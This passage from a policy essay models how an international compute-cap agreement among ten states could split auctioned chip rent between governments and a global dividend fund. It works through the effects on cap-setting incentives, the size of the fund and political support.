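Several of these rules work better together. Suppose ten states, home to a quarter of the world's people, agree on the following in the original market:

1. An auction collects the whole rent, so chipmakers gain nothing from a looser cap.
2. The ten governments receive a fixed $100 billion a year in total, which has to cover inspections and compensation.
3. The rest goes into a saved fund, which pays out 3 percent of its value each year in equal shares to everyone in the world.
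4. Neither the governments nor the fund may borrow against future rents.
5. A technical office calculates the cap from a published formula. Loosening it beyond that takes eight votes, and tightening it takes four.

Under a cap of 4 million chips, the rent is $240 billion. The governments receive $100 billion of it and the fund saves $140 billion. Under a cap of 8 million, the governments still receive $100 billion and the fund saves $220 billion. The extra $80 billion therefore reaches people only through the dividend, which grows by $2.4 billion a year. A quarter of that, $0.6 billion, goes to people in the ten states.

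The table shows what the ten states and their people would gain from one year at 8 million chips instead of 4 million. The last column is the sum of all later payments, discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Rules on the money | Gain in the first year of payments | Value of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Fixed sum for governments, the rest saved for the ten states' own people | $2.4 billion | $80 billion |
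| Fixed sum for governments, the rest saved for everyone in the world | $0.6 billion | $20 billion |

In the earlier model, with w = 1 and no rules, a cap-setter that values both money and safety chose a cap of 6 million chips when 4 million was safe. Under the full design, it chooses about 4.03 million if it counts only the first year's payments. If it counts all future payments, it chooses 4.8 million, because a quarter of the extra rent eventually reaches its own people. If the money were instead saved for the ten states' own people, a cap-setter that counts all future payments would still choose 6 million.

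The rules on money also weaken the incentive to set the cap tighter than safety requires. If safety allows 12 million chips, tightening the cap to 8 million would earn the states an extra $80 billion a year in an auction without these rules. The design reduces that gain by the same proportions. The voting rule makes tightening easier, but the states have much less financial reason to do it.

The saved fund could replace rent lost in an emergency. After ten years at a cap of 4 million, it would hold at least $1.4 trillion, enough to pay the governments their $100 billion a year for 14 years if chip production stopped. But a halt in the first year would leave them with almost nothing. They would also need the savings if demand for chips collapsed, since in the earlier example of falling demand the rent never exceeded $80 billion at any cap.

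The design depends heavily on who would receive the money and how patient they were. It also assumes that governments cannot recover the dividend by cutting other payments to the same people. Governments could do this to their own citizens, by trimming pensions as the dividend grew, but that would only move money from those citizens to their treasuries. The table already counts what those citizens receive, so the move would not raise the ten states' total gain.

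### What the rules would cost

Under this design, the ten governments would have less than half of the rent to spend. If they divided it equally, each would receive $10 billion a year instead of $24 billion. The $1 billion for inspections would be safe if inspections were paid for first, but much less would be left for workers who lost their jobs, companies with idle factories and countries that had to give up plans for their own data centers. Some countries might refuse to join without a larger payment, and chips in a country outside the agreement could be more dangerous than a cap set slightly too high.

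The dividend would also be too small to win much public support. The first payment would be about 50 cents a person, rising to about $5 after ten years at a cap of 4 million, compared with $690 a year in the earlier example of a dividend for Americans alone. Alaskans fought hard for their checks, but few people would campaign to save a compute cap over payments this small. The features that stop the money from pushing the cap up also stop it from building support for having a cap, and an agreement without support could collapse.

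The members could compromise by paying their own people a larger share for the first few years, when the agreement was most fragile, and reducing it on a schedule fixed in advance. But Alaska's elections suggest that politicians would promise voters to cancel the reduction.

States can also repeal any of these rules. They would be most tempted to do so when short of money, and a fund of $1.4 trillion would add to the temptation. Delaying any change to the rules on money by five years could help, because the officials who voted for it would often be out of office before the money arrived. A state that could not wait could still leave the agreement, which would free it from the cap as well as the rules.
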